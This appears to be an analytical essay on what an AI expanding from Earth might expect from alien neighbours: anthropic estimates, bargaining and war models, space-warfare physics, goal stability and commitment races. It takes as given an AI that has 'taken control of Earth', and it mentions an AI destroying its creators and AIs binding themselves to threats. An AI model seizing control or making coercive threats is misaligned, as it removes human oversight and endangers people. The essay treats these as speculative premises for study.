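SIA also implies that humanity is less likely to become an expanding civilization. Empty space limits the number of civilizations that expand, but not the number that never do. Many more civilizations can therefore reach humanity's stage if nearly all of them fail to go further. Katja Grace made a similar argument about the Milky Way in 2010, which became known as the SIA doomsday argument.

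*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) calculates how the self-indication assumption (SIA) affects estimates of expansion between galaxies. Let q be the probability that a civilization at humanity's stage goes on to expand. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who initially considered q = 50% and q = 0.5% equally likely should end up favoring 0.5% by 100 to 1. If expansion requires surviving several independent dangers, SIA lowers the estimated chance of surviving each one in the same way.

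In these models, doom means failing to expand, whether a civilization dies out or chooses to stay home. The Center on Long-Term Risk paper points out that an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and then expand. That would count as a success in these models, so the argument gives no particular reason to expect an AI takeover of that kind.

The argument also weakens if expanding civilizations run simulations of civilizations like ours. If each expander runs a fixed number of simulations of its own past, nearly all observers like us would be simulated, and their number would be proportional to f × L rather than L. The extra factor of f cancels the preference for universes in which few civilizations expand.

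SIA shifts the estimate of expansion speed even more, because slow expanders leave far more space empty. Olson and Ord imagine hearing two equally convincing lectures, one implying a top practical speed of about 0.1c and the other about 0.9c. SIA divides the probability of each speed by the cube of that speed, which favours the slower one by 729 (9³) to 1. They treat this as a test of SIA, since if engineers found that spacecraft can go much faster than expected, something would be wrong with SIA or the model. The pessimism about survival would then lose its support too.

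A perfect search that found no expanding civilizations would cancel the shift towards slow speeds, but not the shift towards low q. Astronomers are far from having done such a search. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, but Ord counts 200,000 times as many reachable galaxies as the survey covered.

The strength of these conclusions is a reason to doubt them. In one thought experiment, a presumptuous philosopher uses SIA to bet on a universe full of life and keeps betting as experimental evidence mounts against it. Olson thinks the use of SIA is the weakest part of his own argument, because the answer hardly depends on when stars form or how uncertain one was at the start. But he also criticizes SSA, which requires an arbitrary choice of reference class and a forecast of how often life will arise in the very distant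 future.

### The case for being alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used neither rule. They asked why people expect alien civilizations to be common. The usual argument multiplies a huge number of stars by a best guess for each condition that intelligent life needs. They object that a best guess hides how little anyone knows about some of these conditions.

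They illustrate this with nine conditions that a star must meet to produce intelligent life, each with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.2. If every probability is 0.1, the middle of its range, one star in a billion produces intelligent life. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each probability could be anywhere in its range, some combinations make intelligent life extremely rare, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%.

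The real uncertainty is much greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking this into account raises the 38% figure to between 39% and 85%. The estimate is lowest when they count only searches for signals from nearby stars, and highest when they assume that nobody has ever permanently settled our part of the galaxy.

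The result depends on the long tail of possibilities in which life is extremely rare, and SIA removes almost all of that tail. If a hypothesis makes civilizations like ours 10²⁰ times rarer, SIA divides its probability by 10²⁰. Cook built his balanced prior to resemble this one, so the gap between under 0.1% and 85% in his table comes from the anthropic rules rather than from disagreement about biology.

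Sandberg and colleagues also counted only civilizations that could be detected today. Even if no other civilization exists now, an AI that expands for billions of years could meet some that evolve later.

There is no accepted way to choose between SIA and SSA. Giving the two equal weight and averaging Cook's balanced results yields about a 57% chance that there are neighbours. This average is not a published estimate, and other weights would give very different answers.

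### Two worlds with neighbours

If neighbours exist, they might be plentiful or few, and the Center on Long-Term Risk paper describes an example of each. Out of a million randomly generated worlds, the crowded one fits the evidence best under SIA. It is also the best single fit under SSA, although under SSA the many worlds in which humans are alone have more probability in total. The world with few neighbours is one that a total utilitarian using anthropic decision theory should bet on.

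| | Best fit under SIA | Total utilitarian's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civilizations at humanity's stage that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expanding civilizations per observable-universe volume | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Expansion speed | 0.8c | 0.85c |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |
| Share of Earth's future light cone that an Earth civilization gets | 0.1% | 31% |

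Earth's future light cone covers the same galaxies as the affectable universe. By Ord's count, 0.1% of them is about 20 million galaxies, which is within the range that Hanson and colleagues predict for a typical territory. The total utilitarian bets on the emptier world because Earth's descendants would control about 300 times as much there, so their choices would matter correspondingly more.

The table gives the waits until a civilization is visible from Earth, but an AI that sets out now could meet one much sooner. Suppose a rival 1.5 billion light-years away also starts today, and it and the AI both expand at 0.8c. Earth would see the rival after 1.5 billion conformal years. The AI's outermost ships would see it after about 830 million, and the frontiers would meet after about 940 million. Earth would see the rival before the frontiers met only if the rival had started more than about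 1.1 billion years ago. Cook gives no meeting times, but this geometry suggests that in the SIA world first contact would probably come less than 1.5 billion years from now.

Contact is unlikely to happen soon in either scenario. Even in the crowded one, the chance that light from an expanding civilization first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

### An AI that has already set out

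An AI that has begun expanding knows that its civilization reached E-Day, which is Olson and Ord's term for the day a civilization begins to expand. Humans today don't know whether theirs will. The chance of reaching E-Day is q, so the AI should multiply the probability of each value of q by q. This exactly cancels the division by q that SIA required, and the doomsday shift disappears. Olson and Ord note that this good news comes too late to guide humanity, but the AI could still use it to estimate what happens to civilizations elsewhere.

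The formulas imply that the AI should expect about as many rivals as before, even though civilizations like its own expand more often than SIA had suggested. Neither paper draws this conclusion. SIA and the empty sky together constrain the number of expanding civilizations, which is q multiplied by the number of civilizations that reach humanity's stage. If q is higher, fewer civilizations must reach that stage, so the AI should expect fewer quiet or extinct civilizations for each rival.

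Reaching E-Day doesn't settle the dispute between SIA and SSA either. The number of civilizations like ours that go on to expand is f × L, the same quantity that appears when expanders run simulations. In the Center on Long-Term Risk paper's calculation for the simulation case, the probability of being alone under SIA stayed below 0.1%. Under SSA, an AI might compare itself with every other civilization that has just begun to expand. The weight would then be (f × L) / (f × A). Because f cancels, the probability of being alone under the balanced prior would still be about 85%. This too is an inference from Cook's formulas, and it assumes, as he does, that all civilizations in a given universe are equally likely to expand.

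The AI could learn more by exploring its own galaxy. At half the speed of light, its ships could cross the Milky Way in roughly 200,000 years, long before any reached the Virgo cluster. They could examine planets around red dwarfs and find out whether complex life can survive there, the question SSA's answer depends on most. They could also look for life that began independently of Earth's.

Finding such life even a few times would rule out most of the extremely low rates of life that make an empty universe plausible, though intelligence might still be rare. The AI would learn much less from finding none. The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, so a complete search could show only that life begins around fewer than roughly one star in 100 billion. The affectable universe has about 2 × 10¹⁸ stars, if Ord's 20 billion galaxies have 100 million stars each on average. Even if life began around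 only one star in a trillion, it would have begun about 2 million times there.

Watching the rest of the sky would take far longer. In the SIA world, expanding civilizations are certain to be visible from Earth within about 4 billion years, so an AI that had seen nothing by then could reject that world. In the total utilitarian's world, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing nothing for 20 billion years. If rivals conceal their expansion as Ord describes, an empty sky would not be good evidence against either world.

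## Two civilizations at a shared border

If an AI from Earth has neighbours, its frontier will eventually touch one of theirs. After that, neither side can take another galaxy in that direction without racing the other to it or seizing it from them. They could agree on a border or fight. Political scientists have a standard model of how states make this choice. It applies fairly well to aliens, because it assumes only that each side pursues its goals consistently and loses something by fighting.

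### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the war would have produced. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to include what stopped them from agreeing.

Suppose the AI and an alien neighbour both want a cluster of galaxies that lies between them, and let the whole cluster be worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the neighbour. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 of the cluster beats war for both. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If the first side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂,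 the first side's share x must satisfy

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The example treats both sides as neutral about risk, which suits an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible. If each extra galaxy matters less than the last, the range of splits both sides would accept gets wider. If both sides value a share at its square root, the AI would accept any share above 0.25 and the neighbour would concede up to 0.91. An AI with an all-or-nothing project is more dangerous. If its plan is worthless with less than nine tenths of the cluster, no split the neighbour would accept would be enough, and the AI will fight for its 60% chance of winning everything.

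### What light shows and what it hides

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It concludes that intelligence alone does not guarantee peace, partly because even very capable agents may disagree about who would win.

If the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8, it will demand at least 0.7 of the cluster. If the neighbour puts the AI's chance at only 0.5, it will offer at most 0.6. No split satisfies both, even though, whatever the true probability is, there is a range of splits that would leave both sides better off than war. Agreement fails whenever the two estimates differ by more than the combined losses from war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

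Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this means that at least one side knows something the other does not. That side may be unable to resolve the disagreement by talking, because a weak side would also claim to be strong and because revealing a plan can stop it from working. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not have convinced the Russians without explaining how it meant to win, which would have made winning less likely.

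Civilizations in space would know some things about each other before they met. In the earlier example of two civilizations that start a billion light-years apart and expand at 0.8c, the AI's ships have about 69 million years to measure how fast the neighbour is spreading, work out when it began, and estimate how much starlight it collects. These measurements should remove much of the disagreement about resources.

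Light from the neighbour's home is much less helpful. The frontiers meet after 625 million years, 500 million light-years from each home, so the light arriving then left the neighbour's home only 125 million years after its expansion began. Nobody at the border can see what has been invented or built there in the 500 million years since.

This matters less if technology has a ceiling and both sides reached it long ago, because neither would have to fear an unknown invention. But each side could still keep its weapons stockpiles, war plans and willingness to accept losses private. A neighbour that had hidden its expansion, as Ord thinks possible, could also arrive before the other side had made any of these measurements.

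### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can agree on their odds of winning and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

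This problem arises when attacking first improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if the neighbour does, and war leaves each side 0.1 worse off whoever wins. The AI then has a reason to attack if peace gives it a share below 0.65, and the neighbour has a reason to attack if peace gives the AI more than 0.55, so under any split at least one side has a reason to attack. If defending is the advantage instead, so that the AI wins with probability 0.45 when it attacks and 0.75 when the neighbour attacks, any split that gives the AI between 0.35 and 0.85 is stable.

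However, weapons that favour attack do not always make war more likely. Fearon points out that some make both total victory and total defeat more probable without giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Sides that care most about survival would then have more reason to settle, because war would be more dangerous to them.

A shift in power can also ruin a deal. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 as the neighbour grows. After that the neighbour will concede no more than 0.3 of the cluster. War now is worth 0.5 to the AI, while the best peace it could hope for is the entire cluster until the shift and 0.3 of it afterwards. If the time before the shift accounts for a tenth of the cluster's total value, that peace is worth

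0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

and the AI fights. If it accounts for half, the best peace is worth 0.65, and there is room for a deal. The neighbour would gladly promise to stay generous, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep its word. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, which is the general name for a failure to agree because one side cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement later.

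Such shifts between whole civilizations would probably be slow. A civilization with a radius of 500 million light-years that is still spreading at 0.8c in other directions adds about 0.5% to its volume every million years, so the two sides would have plenty of time to adjust their border.

Within a newly reached galaxy, power could shift much faster. If ships can launch again within ten thousand years, as Olson assumed, a few machines that arrived first might control a large industry by then. Latecomers would have a reason to attack before that happened. The first arrivals could offer to stop building, but this would prevent an attack only if the latecomers believed them. Some galaxies would be useful bases for taking others, so giving one up would weaken a side in every later negotiation. Powell's examples of this problem include the Golan Heights in 1967.

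No outside authority would enforce a treaty between the two civilizations. A third civilization 300 million light-years away would not learn of a violation for 300 million years, and its forces would take even longer to arrive.

### Indivisible prizes and a taste for harm

Galaxies are easy to divide, since each contains millions or billions of stars. But two AIs might want something only one of them can have. For example, one might insist that nobody in the cluster ever create beings that can suffer, while the other wants to create them.

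The two sides could hold a lottery instead of fighting. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.4 to the neighbour, which is 0.1 more than each would expect from war. But if the neighbour loses the draw, it has nothing, while war would still be worth 0.3 to it. Clifton and colleagues explain that a lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result. Powell similarly argues that the bargaining range still exists when a prize is indivisible. In practice, an indivisible prize is therefore another commitment problem. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else.

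War is also more likely if one side enjoys hurting the other. If the AI counts each unit the neighbour loses as half a unit gained, the smallest share of the cluster it will accept rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. If the neighbour feels the same way, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range disappears and neither gains anything from peace.

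Clifton and colleagues think such extreme spite is unlikely, but they describe how training could produce a milder form. If developers select AI systems for outscoring their opponents, a system can succeed by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own. An AI could also learn vindictiveness from human behaviour, even if people would disown it on reflection. An AI without rivals on Earth would have little occasion to show such a trait, so the trait might go unnoticed until the AI met another civilization.

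### Attack and defence between galaxies

Much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued in 2026 that defenders do, following an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He imagines two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, and neither side can break the known laws of physics.

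The fastest weapon is a laser. If a civilization could combine beams from stars across its galaxy, it might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. (Wiblin says microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures.) The target would get no warning, since nothing travels faster than light.

But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years, but a habitat that occasionally changes its orbit at random could be almost anywhere by then.

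A projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light can correct its course as it approaches, so it can hit a moving habitat. But a defender who spots the launch has up to about a quarter of a million years of warning. The defender can also deflect the projectile without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and boil off some of its surface, which pushes it sideways. It will then probably fly on into empty space.

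Invasion ships have the hardest task because they must slow down, which takes thousands of years and is visible to everyone in the target galaxy. When they arrive, the defenders have all their industry nearby, while the invaders' reinforcements are millions of years away.

A cautious defender could therefore dismantle its stars, distribute the hydrogen among billions of mobile habitats, and keep hidden weapons for retaliation. Wiblin concludes that conquerors would usually lose more than they gained and that the universe would settle into a stable patchwork. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own territory. In the bargaining model, an attacker with a 20% chance of victory and a loss of 0.4 from fighting values war at −0.2, so it would prefer peace even if it got none of the disputed territory. An attacker that hated its neighbour's way of life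 might still fight, though Wiblin suspects that it could often get what it wanted while losing less by negotiating.

An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the overall conclusion but disputes several of the steps. Its main objection is that laser beams spread out. For a beam of wavelength λ that leaves a mirror of width D and travels a distance L, the spot has a radius of about

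r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

Infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent 2.5 million light-years from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, makes a spot with a radius of about 29 million kilometres. To shrink that radius to 300 kilometres, the attacker would need a mirror, or an array of mirrors working as one, nearly 100 million kilometres wide. The width given in the critique is at least a thousand times greater, which looks like an overestimate.

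The wide spot would still be deadly to a planet. If a swarm of 1,000-kilometre mirrors around one Sun-like star aimed all the star's light at one place, everything inside the spot would receive about a hundred times as much light as Earth gets from the Sun. Another objection in the critique is that an array spanning a galaxy could not coordinate its beams during a battle, because no signal could cross it in time. This delay would prevent quick changes of target, but an attacker could schedule a first strike on a planet long in advance.

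The critique also questions whether deflecting projectiles would take little energy. Its example is a million-tonne projectile travelling at 0.9c, one light-hour away. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender has 4,000 seconds to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which takes about 10²⁰ joules. This example allows the defender too much time. A defender who had to wait for light from the projectile before firing back would have only about 210 seconds left once the laser hit, and would need to push roughly 20 times as hard.

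Even so, launching the projectile takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly 60,000 times the energy the defender would then use. Hanson and colleagues estimate a range of territory sizes in which the largest is only 300 times the smallest. On these figures, a much bigger civilization could not win just by launching more projectiles, as long as the defender detected them. Detecting them could be difficult, however, because an attacker could send cold, dark projectiles that split into many smaller ones near the target.

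Other objections weaken particular tactics. Invasion ships could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between stars, but the braking would still be visible. Spreading out would make each of a civilization's habitats hard to hit from another galaxy, but it would not hide the civilization, because the habitats would give off as much waste heat as before.

Defence might also require sacrifices that these comparisons leave out. If the most productive structures are too large to dodge an attack, a civilization has to give them up for as long as it fears one, even if none comes. Some physicists' theories also allow for vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Mobile habitats would not protect against it, though it would also destroy whoever started it.

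The critique's most important objection is that Wiblin and Millidge assume equally advanced opponents, when real ones would probably be unequal. Contact at a frontier would also differ from their scenario because it would happen in the galaxies that each side had reached most recently, not in galaxies that their owners had fully developed and prepared for war. If ships from both sides reached the same galaxy, they would fight across tens of thousands of light-years at most, and sometimes only a few. Their aim would be far better at that range, and neither side would yet have a network of sensors and lasers.

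Defence is therefore probably weakest where the two sides first meet, but the stakes there are relatively small. At the growth rate above, the space a civilization had taken in the last million years would make up about 0.5% of its territory. Short wars over the outermost galaxies, followed by a stable border, seem more likely than the conquest of either civilization.

### Looking inside a stranger's mind

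AIs may have ways to build trust that states lack. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI might be able to inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal from it, rather than having to guess. If that proved too hard, both could redesign themselves to be easier to read. They could also supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted to represent their joint interests.

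Clifton and colleagues describe how two AIs could share information without revealing everything. Each makes a copy of itself, and the copies examine each other and report back only what the negotiators need, such as who would probably win a war. An AI with a secret weapon could agree to reveal its strength if the other first committed not to exploit what it learned. Instead of fighting, they could then hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. To make a treaty binding, they could build a successor AI whose goal was to carry it out.

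Being able to prove their strength can also be enough to lead civilizations to reveal it. The strongest would want to show their strength. Any civilization that stayed silent would then look weaker than those, so the next strongest would gain by revealing its strength too, and so on until only the weakest had a reason to stay silent. This would not happen if civilizations could not prove their strength without also showing an enemy how to defeat them.

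Opening its mind to an alien would be most dangerous for an AI if the alien were a stranger. The AI would expose its goals, its abilities and any flaws the alien could exploit. A more advanced alien might exploit those flaws at once while presenting a false mind that looked trustworthy. The AI could not rule this out beforehand, because it would not know how advanced the alien was. Both sides might therefore reasonably refuse to open their minds.

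Clifton and colleagues discuss three reasons why AGIs might fail to use such methods. Two, competitive pressure and immature technology, mainly concern early AI development on Earth and should matter little after hundreds of millions of years. The third could still apply. A vast civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only through simulations that require a lot of computation, and they might never be sure that the details they received were real.

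The two civilizations could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty between them. Both could inspect it without letting the other side inspect their own minds, but the more advanced partner could hide a flaw in the design. The AI could also enforce the treaty only if both sides gave it real power, and neither would want to go first. They could hand over power a little at a time, so that a side betrayed at any stage would lose only a small part of what it had.

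Clifton and colleagues warn that a modest improvement in the ability to make binding commitments could encourage an AI to make more threats, some of which it would carry out. Inspection could come too late if the two sides had already bound themselves to incompatible demands before contact.

Still, the two sides can settle without knowing everything about each other. In the earlier example, the AI put its chance of victory at 0.8 and the neighbour put it at 0.5. If the AI could safely prove enough to raise the neighbour's estimate to 0.65, the neighbour would offer up to 0.75, and the AI would accept anything above 0.7. If each side stood to lose 0.2 from war instead of 0.1, they could settle without any inspection, because the AI would accept 0.6 and the neighbour would concede as much as 0.7.

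## What the AI must settle before its frontier leaves

A meeting with aliens a billion years away matters even to an AI that has only just taken control of Earth. Its ships will arrive at the border carrying only the goals and instructions they left with, plus any messages that catch up with them on the way. The AI on Earth cannot take part in the negotiations, so it has to send any policy it wants the ships to follow when they leave or soon after.

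### Earth learns last

In the earlier example, the AI from Earth and an alien civilization 1 billion light-years away both start expanding at 0.8c today. Their frontiers meet 375 million years before the first light from the aliens' expansion reaches Earth, because each frontier covers only half the distance that the light must travel. If both sides start at the same time and expand at more than half the speed of light, their frontiers always meet before that light reaches Earth.

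The ships cannot warn Earth before the aliens' first light reaches it. Even if they report that light as soon as they see it, the report travels home alongside it.

| Event | Million years after departure |
|---|---|
| Earth sends the last message that can reach the border before contact | 125 |
| The AI's outermost ships see the aliens' first light | 556 |
| The frontiers meet | 625 |
| Earth sees the aliens' first light and receives the ships' report | 1,000 |
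| Earth learns that the frontiers have met | 1,125 |
| Earth's reply to the first report reaches the border | 1,500 |

Earth's first advice about these aliens reaches the border 875 million years after contact. If the aliens had started expanding earlier, Earth would see them sooner, but rarely soon enough to help. They must have started at least 972 million years before the AI for Earth to see them and get a message to the border before contact. Their light would then reach Earth no later than 28 million years after the AI's departure.

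Before its ships leave, the AI must settle which later messages they should obey and what they may decide alone. Other decisions can wait, because the ships can think for themselves and the AI on Earth can keep thinking and sending them general advice. It can do this for 125 million years if the ships travel at 0.8c, 56 million years at 0.9c, and only 5 million years at 0.99c, because messages take longer to catch faster ships.

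### How much conversation distance allows

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how often a distant colony could exchange messages with home. He treats the radius of the affectable universe, which he puts at about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. Ships that travel a distance R at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, use up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the meantime. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another R. If exactly n messages can pass, one after another, starting with the colony's first, then in billions of light-years

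R/v + nR = 16.6

R = 16.6v / (1 + nv)

Ships travelling at 0.8c could eventually reach galaxies 13.3 billion light-years away. Colonies more than 7.4 billion light-years away, which would make up 83% of the civilization's final volume, could never get a message home. Only colonies within 5.1 billion light-years, about 6% of the volume, could send a message home and receive a reply. The share of the volume that could never get a message home would be half at 0.26c and seven eighths near the speed of light.

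The expansion of space limits how many messages two galaxies can exchange, but this limit doesn't apply within the Local Group because gravity holds it together. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group, is about 6 million light-years away and could exchange roughly 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before expansion cut them off. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. Each message could be as long as the sender liked.

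Olson assumes that no neighbour stops the expansion. If Hanson and colleagues are right, the AI will meet a neighbour long before its colonies go out of contact, and the main problem will be communication delay. In the example, a colony at the border, 500 million light-years from Earth, could exchange about 32 messages with home. Cook's total utilitarian should bet on an emptier world, where the AI gets 31% of the affectable universe. If that territory is roughly spherical, about two thirds of it can never contact Earth.

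A central authority could not manage a border dispute if each reply took a billion years to arrive, so the AI might no longer count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. It could still act as one agent if each part made the decisions the others would have made in its place, but all the parts would have to keep the same goals and reason in much the same way.

An AI's goals would also affect how it expands. Bostrom argued that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather distant resources for building computers and fortifications. Olson replied that colonies that could never contact home would be worthless to such an AI, so it should stop before founding them. But if each settled galaxy had its own reasons to settle the next, expansion would continue even if goals drifted. Aliens would then meet the descendants that had kept expanding, whose goals might differ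 greatly from those of the AI that left Earth.

### Keeping the same goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. An AI can store a complete copy of its original mind and consult it about cases that no written rule covers. Comparing several copies makes accidental errors rare. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of giving a wrong result, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five.

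Comparing copies does not prevent an AI from changing its goals as it learns. This could happen even if its hardware worked perfectly, especially if its values, like those of humans, are mixed up with its habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to. They propose starting fresh copies of the original mind for important decisions and frequently resetting the copies that do everyday work. Copies that have learned less could also supervise those that have learned more.

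Distance weakens one of these safeguards. Finnveden and colleagues prefer that one central authority interpret complicated goals for everyone, because separate interpreters might come to disagree and even fight. They accept that this works only as far as communication allows. A border 500 million light-years away would need its own interpreters. They suggest that separated branches could carry the same procedure for settling their differences when they meet again.

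Small risks of drift also add up. If ships travel 3 million light-years at a time, the border is about 167 journeys from home. If each journey carries a 0.1% chance of a lasting change in goals, the chance of at least one change by the border is 15%. With a 1% chance per journey, it is 81%.

An institution could reduce drift further by refusing to learn. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. For example, it could stop doing philosophy or avoid any information that made its copies disagree. But an alien civilization would probably be the strangest thing the AI had ever studied, and an AI that reset itself whenever a new idea unsettled it might negotiate badly.

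Finnveden and colleagues say that lock-in is feasible but don't claim that anyone will choose it, and they name alien civilizations as the most likely thing to disrupt it. Holden Karnofsky had earlier listed billion-year stability among the weakest parts of his own case for this century's importance, in the Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*. He supported the stability claim partly with informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden and colleagues' later report makes a much fuller case, but nobody has tested any institution or machine over even a tiny fraction of a billion years.

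### Demands fixed before contact

An AI that can preserve its goals for a billion years can also keep a threat in force that long. Suppose the AI and a neighbour are equally strong, and a war over a cluster of galaxies would cost each side a quarter of the cluster's value, so each side values war at 0.25 of the cluster. Without prior commitments, they split the cluster equally. But each side could send out its ships with a binding instruction to fight unless they get 0.7 of the cluster. The table gives the AI's result first.

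| | Neighbour flexible | Neighbour committed to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| AI committed to 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A flexible side gives in to a committed one, because getting 0.3 is better than war. If both are committed, their demands add up to 1.4 and they fight, even though any split giving each side between 0.25 and 0.75 would have been better for both.

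Let q be the probability that the neighbour is committed. Committing is better for the AI if

0.7(1 − q) + 0.25q > 0.5(1 − q) + 0.3q

which holds whenever q is below 0.8. If each side commits with probability 0.8, neither can do better by changing its policy, but they go to war 64% of the time and each expects only 0.34. A more destructive war makes commitment less attractive. If war costs each side as much as the whole cluster is worth, the threshold falls to 0.2, and war happens 4% of the time.

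*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about consequences could race to make such commitments. These agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The first to commit therefore has a large advantage, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Being first depends on what each agent knows rather than on the date, because a commitment influences others only if they learn of it before making their own.

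In the example at 0.8c, each side's ships see the other's first light at the same time. Before then, neither side can respond to the other's commitments unless it predicts them. Kokotajlo thinks such predictions would make the race even more intense.

The two sides could end up at war even if both wanted to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then bind themselves to punish bullies. When they meet many years later, they discover that they define bullying differently, and they go to war. One AI might consider it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

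These rules can give similar but incompatible answers. Suppose the AI values galaxies in proportion to their number, the neighbour values them in proportion to the square root of their number, and war would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution gives the AI 66.7% of the cluster, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the AI insisted on the Nash solution and the neighbour insisted on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both would end up with nothing because they disagreed over less than 5% of the cluster.

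### Committing early or waiting

The argument for committing early is that flexible agents are easy to exploit. If a neighbour can tell that the AI will accept anything better than war, it has good reason to demand 0.7. The argument for waiting is that the AI knows least at the beginning. It has never met an alien, cannot tell how strong its neighbours will be, and may not yet understand bargaining well. Kokotajlo thinks that agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but that each has an incentive to commit sooner.

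Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might make a dangerous commitment, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to do so before it was wise enough to choose a better one. People today rarely make devastating threats or fight costly wars, but he argues that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its own code. It might also care little about its reputation if it did not expect to meet other powers that would exploit weakness. A singleton could easily make that mistake, since nobody on Earth could exploit it.

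Kokotajlo also considers whether an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes so but would not rely on it. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

For contact between galaxies, the argument for waiting seems stronger. In the example, Earth can send revisions for 125 million years, and the AI aboard the ships can keep thinking for 500 million more. Committing early would give the AI an advantage only if the neighbour's ships, hundreds of millions of light-years away, could see convincing evidence of the commitment in the first light they saw. The greater danger is that the AI binds itself in its first years, perhaps to deter rivals on Earth, and then keeps that commitment when it should revise it.

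The AI could also make a more modest commitment. Binding demands conflict only if they add up to more than the whole cluster. An AI that insists on at least 0.4 of the cluster would refuse a demand for 0.7, but it could still agree with any neighbour that insists on 0.6 or less.

Another approach is to limit the damage when demands conflict. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist another's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster. In the fairness example, a simple rule with that effect would leave the disputed 5% of the cluster empty. Each side would get what the other did not demand, so neither could gain by exaggerating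 its own demand.

### How patient the AI must be

The AI has a reason to prepare for contact only if it cares about the very distant future. If it discounts at a constant rate r, it multiplies value t years away by e⁻ʳᵗ. At a rate of one millionth per year, the multiplier for value a billion years away is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

| Discount rate per year | Time for value to halve | Weight on value a billion years away |
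|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 years | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million years | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion years | 90% |

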